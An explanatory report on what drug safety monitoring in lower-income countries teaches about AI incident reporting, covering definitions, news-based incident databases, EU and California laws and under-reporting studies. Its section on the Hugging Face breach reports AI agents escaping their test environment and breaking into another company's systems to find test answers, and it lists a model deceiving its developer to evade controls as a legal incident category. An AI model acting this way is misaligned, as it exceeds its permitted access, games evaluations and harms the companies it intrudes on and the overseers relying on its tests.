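# Lessons from drug safety monitoring for AI incident reporting in lower-income states

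## How a drug safety report travels, and what would count as an AI incident

Pharmacovigilance, or drug safety monitoring, is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harm from medicines already in use. Nearly every country now does some of it. AI incident reporting is a newer practice that applies the same idea to AI systems. People record the harm these systems cause when used in hospitals, banks and schools or on phones, so that others can find patterns and act on them. As of May 2026, most AI use worldwide fell outside any incident reporting framework, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

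Poorer countries have decades of experience monitoring drug safety with too little money and too few staff, and researchers have measured much of what happened. Most of that research covers "low- and middle-income countries", a group that includes countries as well off as Brazil and Malaysia. "Lower-income states" here means only countries that the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income.

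### Why monitoring goes on after approval

Regulators approve medicines based on clinical trials, which are short and involve small, selected groups of people. According to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* page, some side effects appear only later, when people with other illnesses take the medicine for years.

Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 people for medicines not aimed at rare diseases, including anyone who took a single dose, and 333 for rare-disease medicines. If a medicine destroys the liver of one user in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case among 1,787 people before approval is about one in six. Among a million users, about a hundred would lose their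 livers.

Evidence on long-term use is even thinner. An international guideline recommends that at least 1,000 people take a long-term medicine before approval, at least 300 of them for six months. Only 83 of the 154 long-term medicines for common diseases are known to have met this recommendation, and the public files for most of the others gave no figure.

The thalidomide disaster prompted governments to act on this weakness. Doctors widely prescribed the drug to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, according to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Pharmacovigilance and Drug Information Centre. Countries could have prevented much of this harm by collecting and sharing reports. Ampadu, Hoekman and colleagues (2018) write in *Organizational capacities of national pharmacovigilance centres in Africa* that this realisation led the World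 Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), to ask member states in 1963 to collect information on serious reactions systematically, especially after a medicine goes on general sale.

Five years later, the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring began as a pilot among ten countries that already had national systems. They pooled their reports because rare reactions are easier to detect in a larger set (Edwards and Olsson 2002, *WHO Programme*). The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden has run the programme's operations since 1978. According to the centre's page *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, the programme has more than 170 members, which together have about 99% of the world's population.

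Poorer countries mostly came to drug safety monitoring late and indirectly, through donor-funded treatment programmes. When donors began to pay for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis treatment on a large scale in the 2000s, millions of Africans gained access to new medicines, and it became clear that hardly anyone was watching for harm. Several African countries set up their national monitoring centres in response. Many of the failures described below stem from these origins.

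### One report, from clinic to warning

Take an invented case. A nurse at a rural clinic sees a nine-year-old girl whose neck and jaw muscles have locked in a spasm. Two days earlier the girl started a malaria medicine that the health ministry introduced that year. The nurse suspects the medicine and fills in a one-page form: age, sex, medicine, dose, dates, what happened. This is a case report, one record of one suspected reaction in one patient. It takes only suspicion, not proof. The whole arrangement, in which an office waits for such forms to arrive, is spontaneous reporting. (Active monitoring, the alternative, follows a defined group of users and looks for harm in them.)

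The reporting chain most often breaks at the start, because nobody writes the report. *Pharmacovigilance in low- and middle-income countries* (Kiguba, Olsson and Waitt, 2023), a review centred on Africa, lists several reasons: too few health workers, very short consultations, forms that need translating into many local languages, and little awareness that reporting exists. Patients also treat themselves with herbal and traditional remedies, so even a nurse who does report may miss some of what the patient took. Under-reporting is a problem in rich countries too.

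If the nurse does fill in the form, it goes on paper or by phone to the national centre, the office in each country that receives and assesses case reports. A pharmacist there enters it in a database and may call the clinic to ask for the dose missing from the form. Ampadu and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 18 African centres in 2015 and 2016. Some centres in the region are only a desk inside the medicines regulator, with one or two people doing all the work. The leader from Cameroon complained of having no internet connection for submitting data. Leaders also described problems in their relations with the disease programmes, and the girl's form might well stay in the malaria programme's office. Some of this has improved. In October 2025, for example, Eritrea trained more than 60 officials to use a phone app for reporting.

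The next step is causality assessment, a judgement of how likely it is that the medicine caused the harm in this case. Assessors check whether the spasm started after the first dose, whether it eased when the girl stopped taking the medicine, and whether tetanus or the malaria itself could explain it. A national committee of outside experts usually assesses serious reactions like hers, while the centre's own staff handle milder ones. For *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*, Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine officials and experts from eight countries and surveyed 50 people in 34 countries. Of the 38 survey respondents whose country had a committee, 21 said that it met quarterly. With quarterly meetings, the girl's case could wait three months for its first review, and longer if funding for the meeting fell through, as it often did.

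The centre also sends the report to VigiBase, the WHO's global database, which the Uppsala centre maintains. By the end of 2024 it held over 40 million reports from over 160 countries, according to the resource profile *VigiBase* (2026). The girl's case may be the only one of its kind on file in her country, and a single case proves very little. VigiBase may hold similar cases from five neighbouring countries, but it may not. In October 2023 the WHO's African region accounted for only 1.1% of the reports, so a reaction to a medicine that people take mainly in Africa can go unnoticed even in the world's largest database of such reports.

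If a search turns up eleven similar reports, most of them in children, that is a signal. According to the WHO manual of pharmacovigilance indicators, a signal is reported information on a possible causal link between a harmful event and a drug, where the link was previously unknown or poorly documented, and it usually takes more than one report to produce one. A signal is only a reason to investigate. Someone has to look for signals, but nine of the 50 people surveyed by Menang and colleagues said that their country did no signal detection, and 22 did not know how often it happened.

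The medicines regulator then weighs the benefit against the risk. It can change the label, warn health workers or the public, restrict the medicine, or withdraw it from sale. Here the medicine cures a disease that kills children and the spasm is treatable, so a warning seems appropriate. Every respondent in the survey reported working procedures for collecting reports, but only 27 of 50 reported them for signal detection and 14 for weighing benefit against risk. Instead, most safety actions in these countries start with a decision in a richer one, and an official from a technical agency told the interviewers that many regulators copy those decisions.

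Last, the warning has to get back to the clinic, as a letter, a bulletin or a new line in the malaria treatment guidelines, so that the nurse can tell the next mother what to watch for. There is least to report about this step. The WHO manual counts the signals that a centre detects and communicates, but notes that the count does not show how good the message was or whether health workers used it.

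Menang and colleagues chose whom to invite to the survey, three-quarters of the respondents came from sub-Saharan Africa, and the interviewed experts gave a more favorable account than the survey respondents did. But these limits do not easily explain the order in which the procedures become less common, and that order matches what assessments found more than ten years earlier.

A very poor country can get most of the way along the chain. Eritrea, where a panel of physicians reviews possible signals, published one that resembles the invented girl's case, linking the malaria combination artesunate-amodiaquine to involuntary muscle movements in children and younger adults. Uganda published another, linking the HIV medicine dolutegravir to high blood sugar.

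### What the WHO asks of a national system

The WHO and its partners have agreed on five minimum requirements for a functioning national system:

1. A national centre with at least one full-time member of staff, stable basic funding, a clear mandate and defined roles, which works with the WHO programme.
2. A spontaneous reporting system with a national form for case reports.
3. A national database, or some other system, for collating and managing the reports.
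4. An advisory committee that can help with causality, with the assessment and management of risk, with case investigations and, if need be, with a crisis.
5. A clear strategy for communication, both in ordinary times and in a crisis.

These demands are modest and almost entirely about what a country has, so a country could meet all five without ever detecting a signal. Many seem to do roughly that. Full membership of the WHO programme implies that the minimum is in place, and about 90 of 131 low- and middle-income countries were full members when the research for *Building functional and sustainable pharmacovigilance systems* (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025) began. By December 2024 only 15 had reached level 3 of 4 on the WHO's scale of regulatory maturity, the level of a well-functioning regulatory system. The comparison is rough, because the scale covers all of medicines regulation,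 but the gap is large.

Joining also takes time. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) reports in *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* (2026) that Belize, with steady technical help, became an associate member in 2020 and a full member in June 2026. One of the three core problems that Ampadu and colleagues identified was that governments seemed indifferent once their centre had been admitted.

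### What counts as an AI incident

The nurse's form relies on a shared definition of an adverse drug reaction. Health workers everywhere more or less agree that it is a harmful, unintended response to a medicine at normal doses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, still found two camps, which disagree over whether an event has to do harm to count.

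The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy states, is in the first camp. Its definition appears in Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system causes harm, whether the trouble lies in how someone built it, in how someone used it or in a malfunction. The link may be indirect, and the harm must be of one of four kinds:

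- injury or damage to people's health, mental health included;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Harm from deliberate misuse counts as an AI incident, and so does harm from two AI systems interacting. The OECD calls an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm, but has not, an AI hazard. This category includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

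The AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers and editors build largely from news stories and other public documents, uses the wider definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, so one prevented by a built-in safeguard does not count.

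In another invented example, the nurse at the same rural clinic uses an AI tool on a tablet to work out doses. The tool suggests ten times the right amount for a feverish toddler.

| What happens next | OECD terms | AI Incident Database terms |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse gives the dose and the child falls ill | AI incident | AI incident |
| The pharmacist spots the error and refuses to dispense | AI hazard | AI incident (near harm) |
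| The tool's own dose limit blocks the suggestion | Arguably an AI hazard | Usually no incident |
| Nobody reads the suggestion | Arguably an AI hazard | Usually an issue or a product error |

The two differ in the second row. The classification there is also uncertain, because if the clinic had assigned the pharmacist to check everything the tool suggests, an editor might treat the pharmacist as part of the system and no longer count a near harm. Such cases are common enough to matter. Of 100 entries that the AI Incident Database shows as classified on this point, 41 involved actual harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Legal definitions of a "serious" incident are narrower still and mostly require harm.

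Drug reporting combines the two definitions. A case report starts from harm, as in the OECD's definition, so the problem the pharmacist caught would not produce one. But the harm need only be alleged, as in the database's definition. For an office of one or two people, whether to count near misses is a practical choice, because they can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt, but each one adds another form to read.

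Drug safety and AI incident reporting also differ in what people count, and this difference may matter more. If a medicine harms 300 children, there should be 300 case reports, and the number is evidence. If a dosing tool makes the same mistake in 300 clinics, it is unclear whether that is one incident or 300, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Signal detection in medicines depends heavily on counting, so a register that records the 300 as a single entry loses the information a drug analyst would look at first.

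### Two imports, one problem

A state that imports most of its medicines and AI is in much the same position with both. The company that made the product is abroad and tested it there. The regulator with enough staff to question the company is also abroad. Any harm falls on local people under local conditions.

Those conditions sometimes change how well a medicine works. Clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, works only after an enzyme in the body converts it, and stroke patients who take it run a higher risk of another stroke if their genes make that enzyme weak. Those genes are more common in some populations than in others, so a conclusion reached in one country may not hold in another. An AI tool that its developer (the organisation that builds it) tested in English may fail in a similar way when its deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) is a clinic where nurses type in Hausa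 and the pharmacy stocks brands not covered in the tool's training or testing. Neither drug trials nor tests of AI tools before release can anticipate all such problems.

Copying a foreign regulator's decision is often sensible, and drug regulators have a formal version of this called reliance, but it works only if a foreign regulator has already made a decision. Menang and colleagues point out that some new vaccines and medicines target diseases found only in poorer countries, and that others, including the COVID-19 vaccines, reached the whole world at about the same time. Simultaneous release is normal for AI. A new version of a chatbot can reach Malawi and the United States on the same day, before any country has a safety record that others could use.

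Lower-income states are also short of information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends reporting of harmful events partly because it narrows the gap between what companies know and what government knows. Many of these companies are based in California. The gap is surely wider for the government of a country where the developer has no office or staff and may not know that anyone uses its product.

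A lesson from drug safety monitoring carries over to AI only if the cause of the success or failure is also present for AI. Drug safety committees meet too seldom because each meeting needs travel money and the time of scarce experts. A committee of outside experts on AI harm would have the same needs, so that lesson carries over. Pooling reports is harder to carry over. Reports from Accra and Lima can be pooled in VigiBase because the tablet is the same substance in both cities, apart from falsified and substandard copies. The developer of an AI system can change it overnight, and each deployer can give it different instructions. Two reports about one product name may therefore describe different products, and pooling them helps only if each report records which version was running.

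## Where AI incidents are recorded now, and which countries are missing

The nurse in the rural clinic has a form and an office for reporting a medicine she suspects, but she almost certainly has neither for the AI tool on her tablet. As of late 2026, AI incidents are usually recorded either when a public database picks up a journalist's article or when a law requires a company to tell a regulator. Newspapers cover some countries far better than others, and the reporting laws are European and American.

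### Databases built from news stories

Researchers who study AI incidents mostly work from three public databases. One of them, the AI Incident Database, relies on volunteers, and anyone can send it an article. By about May 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Most contributors submit stories they come across while reading the news, but some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to follow the news in other languages. Human editors then check each event against its definition of an incident and group the articles about it under one entry, which had produced 1,460 incidents by that date.

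The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor with far less human labour. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. At the same date the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software groups articles in four-day windows, so a court case or long feature weeks after the event can be recorded as a second incident. The monitor also picks up trend pieces that describe no particular event.

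The third is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), which also records controversies, such as disputes over the material a company used to train its models. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, submitted one incident to AIAAIC and another to the AI Incident Database to see how the process worked. Both databases accept reports from anyone, review them before publishing, and offer no reward for reporting.

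The apparent size of the problem depends on the database. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143, AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47, about one twenty-fourth of the OECD figure. These counts exclude duplicates, which may explain part of the gap.

A few people and news outlets supply much of the volunteer database. Agarwal and Nene found that, as of May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of its published incidents. The Guardian was the most common source, with 143 articles, followed by The Verge with 95 and The New York Times with 94.

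Companies disclose few AI incidents themselves. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the three databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. They could compare 1,901 of these with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. In one incident, a change to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose that type of risk before or after the change. The databases are therefore close to the only public record of such harm, and unlike VigiBase, they are built from news reports.

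### What companies must report by law

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duty to report AI incidents. Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it happened. A provider is the system's developer or a firm that sells someone else's system under its own name. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose or is part of certain regulated products.

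The developer must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or is part of a widespread infringement. The developer may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authorities have seven days to act.

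The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply the article. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft guidance would cover indirect harm, such as harm that occurs only after a clinician acts on an AI system's wrong medical analysis.

All this has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably does not matter much yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. The amending regulation, published on the EU's legal portal EUR-Lex, does not postpone Article 73, but it does postpone the section that determines which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 places a duty on the developers of high-risk systems,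 so it has little to apply to while no system legally falls into that class. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, and developers of high-risk systems for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

Article 55 imposes a separate duty, which is already in force. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must report incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires authorities to publish the reports they receive.

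California's SB 53 applies to a handful of companies that build the most advanced models. Sidhu and colleagues list its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
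- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The company has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

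| Duty | Who reports | What sets it off | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | In force on paper, with little to apply to before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | In force |
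| California SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A few frontier developers | California's definition | Starts in 2027 |

These laws do little for people elsewhere. Suppose a company sells the same high-risk triage tool to hospitals in Lyon and Dakar, and a patient dies in each city because of it. Once the postponed rules apply, the company must report the death in Lyon to the French authorities. Article 73 directs reports to the EU member state where the incident occurred, so it provides no authority to receive a report of the death in Dakar. Whether Senegal could demand a report itself depends on its legal power over foreign companies.

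### The Hugging Face breach

These laws faced their first large test in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its own agents, which had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A background paper for a California Assembly hearing describes an agent that escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to its test.

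California's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. State officials said that it fell below the reporting threshold, probably because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this was a breach of computer systems. The threshold was lower until an amendment limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, evidently of the same bill. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI, and none of those triggered the law either, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. OpenAI has since asked the state to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information.

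The EU did somewhat better. OpenAI notified the European authorities, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act, though future ones may not be. But the notification did not guarantee that outsiders would learn what went wrong, because the EU rules require no independent investigation and do not make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, policy brief, September 2026). The Commission can still choose to investigate. In early December, after nearly five months, it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal probes that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

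A GovAI brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that serious cases lead to an independent investigation. It also notes that the public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Poorer countries have few of these. Hugging Face, a technology company, could detect an intruder, and people listen when it publishes a warning. If agents had broken into the patient records of a provincial hospital in Tanzania, nobody there would have known unless the hospital noticed or the developer decided to tell it.

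### One wrong answer and six filters

Most harm from AI will be smaller and less dramatic than the Hugging Face breach, and many more things can keep it out of the record. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database.

In another invented case, a mother near Kano, in northern Nigeria, asks a health chatbot in Hausa what to do about her baby's diarrhoea. The chatbot misinterprets a word and tells her to hold back fluids until the diarrhoea stops, which is dangerous. Two days later the baby is in hospital, severely dehydrated.

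To be recorded, a harm must first be recognised, and here it looks like the illness. Babies with diarrhoea often become dehydrated, so nobody on the ward notices anything unusual. The girl whose jaw locked after a malaria medicine was much easier to notice.

Next, someone has to connect the harm to an AI system. A nurse will ask what the baby has eaten and drunk and which medicines it has had, but probably not whether the mother looked for advice on her phone. If the mother mentions the chatbot, the staff may assume she misunderstood it. If a doctor suspects the chatbot and asks it the same question the next day, the answer may well be correct.

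A record of the incident also has to exist and survive. The hospital will probably record only "diarrhoea, severe dehydration". The conversation stays on the family's shared phone until someone deletes it. The company may have a copy on its servers, but it cannot tell which conversations led to hospital treatment.

Even if a doctor writes it all down, the record must still reach someone who will report it. This is the fourth filter, disclosure. Nigeria's drug safety form has a field for the name of a medicine, and the chatbot is not one. The doctor could complain to the charity that runs the service, but the charity may depend on a donor and would have good reason to fix the fault quietly. Drug safety has a national centre to receive reports, while nearly every country lacks an office that does this for AI.

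Perhaps a Hausa-language radio station hears about the baby and runs the story. To pass the fifth filter, capture, the story has to reach a database. The OECD monitor will pick it up only if the news platform it uses carries an article about it. The story will enter the AI Incident Database only if a contributor comes across it, and most contributors find incidents in their ordinary reading.

Finally, the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. This one probably fits both the OECD's and the AI Incident Database's, though an editor at the latter might ask whether the baby would have become as ill without the chatbot.

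This case passes the definition of an AI incident, on which experts have spent years, more easily than any other filter. It would most likely have been lost at the first or second. Drafting a definition would therefore be the wrong first step for a health ministry, and adding one question to the admission form about advice from a phone might do more.

The baby's case is at least a single event with a date. According to the framework, slow, diffuse harms are the least likely to reach a database. Its hypothetical example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No borrower has the money to sue and no journalist notices. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern.

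### Three countries, 60% of the entries

The best measurement of the resulting imbalance is more than two years old. Agarwal and Nene took all 905 incidents in the AIAAIC repository as of 5 May 2024 and counted them by the country listed for each.

| Country label in AIAAIC | Share | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.9% | 424 |
| United Kingdom | 6.5% | 59 |
| China | 5.9% | 53 |
| United States and global | 2.9% | 26 |
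| Global | 2.3% | 21 |
| India | 2.3% | 21 |
| Canada | 2.0% | 18 |
| All other labels | 31.3% | 283 |

The top three make up 59.3%, which the two researchers round to 60%. They list only the seven most common labels, so the last row covers the rest, including all of Africa and Latin America and most of Asia and Europe. No country in that row can have more than 18 entries under its own name. Per person, the United States had more than 80 times as many entries as India.

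The country label records the "geographic origin and/or primary extent" of an incident, so it mixes the place where a system came from with the place where it did harm. An American chatbot that misleads someone in Nairobi could go under the United States, Kenya or both. Part of the American share may therefore reflect where the companies are based. In 2024 the AI Incident Database had no country field, so Agarwal and Nene could say only that its incidents predominantly involved systems from American companies.

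There is little sign that this has changed. In September 2026, the five newest entries on the AI Incident Database's home page came from California, Florida, Kansas, Australia and Switzerland. The Kansas entry, about a police lieutenant who used licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife, was based on a news story from October 2022. Five entries are too few to show a pattern, but a local story from Kansas took almost four years to reach the database, so one broadcast on Hausa-language radio may never reach it.

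None of this shows that AI does less harm in poorer countries, or that it does more. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates three things that a raw count runs together:

entries = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

A country can have few entries because few people there use AI, because the AI they use is relatively safe, or because almost none of the incidents there are recorded. It is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

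Weak reporting alone could account for a very large gap. The framework treats the biases at the different filters as multiplying. If, for illustration, half of all harms got through each of six filters in a rich country and a quarter did in a poor one, one harm in 64 would reach the database from the rich country and one in 4,096 from the poor one. The twofold difference at each filter would become a 64-fold difference overall, which is not far from the difference between India and the United States. This doesn't prove that weak reporting explains India's low count, and lower use must explain some of it, but it does mean that the count is very weak evidence about harm.

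Even in the US, which has the best coverage, the databases capture very few incidents. The framework's main case study is about how often chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general trend pieces, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

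They then estimated the number of such conversations from OpenAI's published share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, its figures on how often its models responded badly, and estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. They arrived at about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the number of conversations in which a chatbot could respond badly in this way tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. So total harm rose by about 70%, while harm per conversation fell by more than 40%. The estimate relies on one company's figures and assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and most bad replies do not end in an injury that a newspaper would cover. But these problems are too small to explain the gap between three cases and four million conversations.

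A lower-income state that wanted to repeat the exercise would lack most of the inputs, because companies seldom publish how many people use their products in a given country or how well the products perform in its languages. The framework recommends giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. That will be the result for most harms in most poor countries, but a ministry will still learn which number to ask the company for.

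### Work outside Europe and the United States

Some of the thinking about how to fill these gaps comes from India, a lower-middle-income country. Agarwal, of the communications ministry's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, and Nene, of the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, compared the two databases. They identified nine gaps and made a recommendation for each.

In 2024 the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had only six fields in common: a number, a title, a description, a date, the developer and the deployer. AIAAIC recorded the country and sector but did not describe who was harmed in the way the AI Incident Database did. The AI Incident Database recorded neither country nor sector, so nobody could merge the two to find out, for example, which patients in which countries had been harmed. Agarwal and Nene want a common set of fields and a standard classification of harms and their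 severity.

The two researchers say both databases under-represent telecommunications and electricity supply. In AIAAIC, by comparison, media, entertainment, sport and the arts account for 21.3% of incidents and the car industry for 9.5%. Failures in telecommunications and electricity may be rarer, but they can affect a whole country, so the researchers propose separate databases for individual sectors. This might suit poor states, because most countries already have a telecoms regulator that deals with the companies concerned, while general AI offices are less common.

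I am less persuaded by the proposal that AI applications should report their own incidents automatically. It would widen the base of reporters cheaply, but software can report only the failures it can detect, and the Hausa chatbot did not detect its error. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services, overseen by professional engineers, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

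They also call for laws that require or encourage reporting sector by sector, and for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, to lead work on common reporting standards that gives priority to developing countries. These are two researchers' recommendations, which governments would still have to adopt. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, as of May 2026 no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York required reports of AI incidents or encouraged voluntary ones. A claim that broad is hard to check, and a search in English could easily miss a rule written in Vietnamese or Portuguese. If the claim is even roughly right, almost no government in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia has an official channel that someone like the doctor in Kano could use.

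Anyone, including an official in Lagos or Dhaka, can submit a case to unofficial channels such as the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC. The volunteer database is small enough that a few dozen careful submissions a year from one country would visibly change the geographic distribution of its records. But someone would first have to tell the official about those cases.

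## Getting people to report

Drug safety offices have relied for sixty years on busy people to notice and report harm, and most harm goes unreported. The usual estimate comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies in 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions that researchers found were missing from the reporting system. In the middle half of the studies, the share was between 82% and 98%.

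To measure under-reporting, researchers search for reactions themselves, for example by reading every patient's notes on a ward or questioning everyone who visits a group of family doctors. Then they check how many of those reactions are in the local or national reporting system. If the search finds 200 reactions and the system contains 12 of them, under-reporting is 188 out of 200, or 94%. This estimate may be too low, because even a careful search misses some reactions, and those are unlikely to be in the reporting system either. It can also overstate the problem, because a thorough search finds upset stomachs from medicines that doctors have prescribed for decades, and regulators don't need reports of all of those.

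Serious reactions are reported a little more often. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was still 95% for serious reactions. In another 19 studies, each looking for one serious reaction to one particular medicine, the median was 85%.

Rich countries under-report too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an estimate that British health workers formally report 10% of reactions or fewer. It also describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin dies and peels away. Doctors reported 4% of Canada's 674 episodes over six years to the national programme, even though the reaction is serious and hard to miss. An Australian hospital did far better, with reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin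 reactions, so a low rate is not inevitable.

Drug safety offices usually compare countries by the number of case reports per million people per year, and 200 is the common benchmark for a system that works well. In 2010, most countries in sub-Saharan Africa sent fewer than 20 reports per million people, while other low- and middle-income countries sent more than 100, according to Kiguba, Karamagi and colleagues (2014), in *Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals*.

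### Twelve hundred reports in a district office

A count can be low even when health workers write reports, because the reports may not be passed on. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) examined records for 2015 to 2019 from the clinics and municipal health office of Ho, a municipality of about 219,000 people in eastern Ghana. It found about 1,230 suspected reactions, of which about 3% had reached the national centre. That share is similar to the international median, but in Ho the reports had already been written. Of the missing reports, 1,188 had reached the municipal health office but had not been sent on. They came from mass programmes: deworming in schools, iron and folate tablets for girls, and community-wide doses of ivermectin, a medicine against parasites.

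If the office had forwarded the reports, Ho would have sent nearly 1,200 per million people a year, about six times the yardstick. The reports that did get through took a median of 41 days. The researchers could count only the reactions that someone had recorded, so the true share of unreported harm in Ho must be higher than 97%. Still, most of the reports missing from the national centre had been written but not forwarded, which is far easier to fix than the habits of several hundred nurses.

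Staff in Malawi also had to know which route to use, because reports of reactions to vaccines went through the vaccination programme and reports on other medicines took a different route. In the first three months of one project, the reports that clinics posted in prepaid envelopes never arrived.

### What health workers say

Researchers have mostly studied under-reporting by asking health workers about it. In Uganda, Kiguba, Karamagi and their co-authors handed out 2,000 questionnaires in 2012 and 2013 and got 1,345 back, most of them from nurses. One respondent in five had suspected a drug reaction in the previous four weeks. Only 15% had reported one in the previous year, usually to someone other than the national centre, and 3% had ever sent the centre a report.

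*Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region* (Osei, Nortey and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2016 survey of 210 pharmacists in and around Ghana's capital. Of the 92 who had seen a reaction in the past year, 15 had reported it. Results were no better in South Africa, a richer, upper-middle-income country. *Knowledge, attitudes and practices of health care professionals towards adverse drug reaction* (Haines, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) found that 16% of 200 staff at public clinics in the Tshwane district had ever reported a reaction.

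The reasons that these health workers gave or agreed with fall into six groups. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Reason | Uganda (1,345 health workers) | Accra region (210 pharmacists) | Tshwane (200 clinic staff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the system | 69% had not heard of the national centre | 50% | 61% |
| No time to fill in a form | 11% | 43% | 44% |
| No forms | – | 66% | 67% did not know where to find one |
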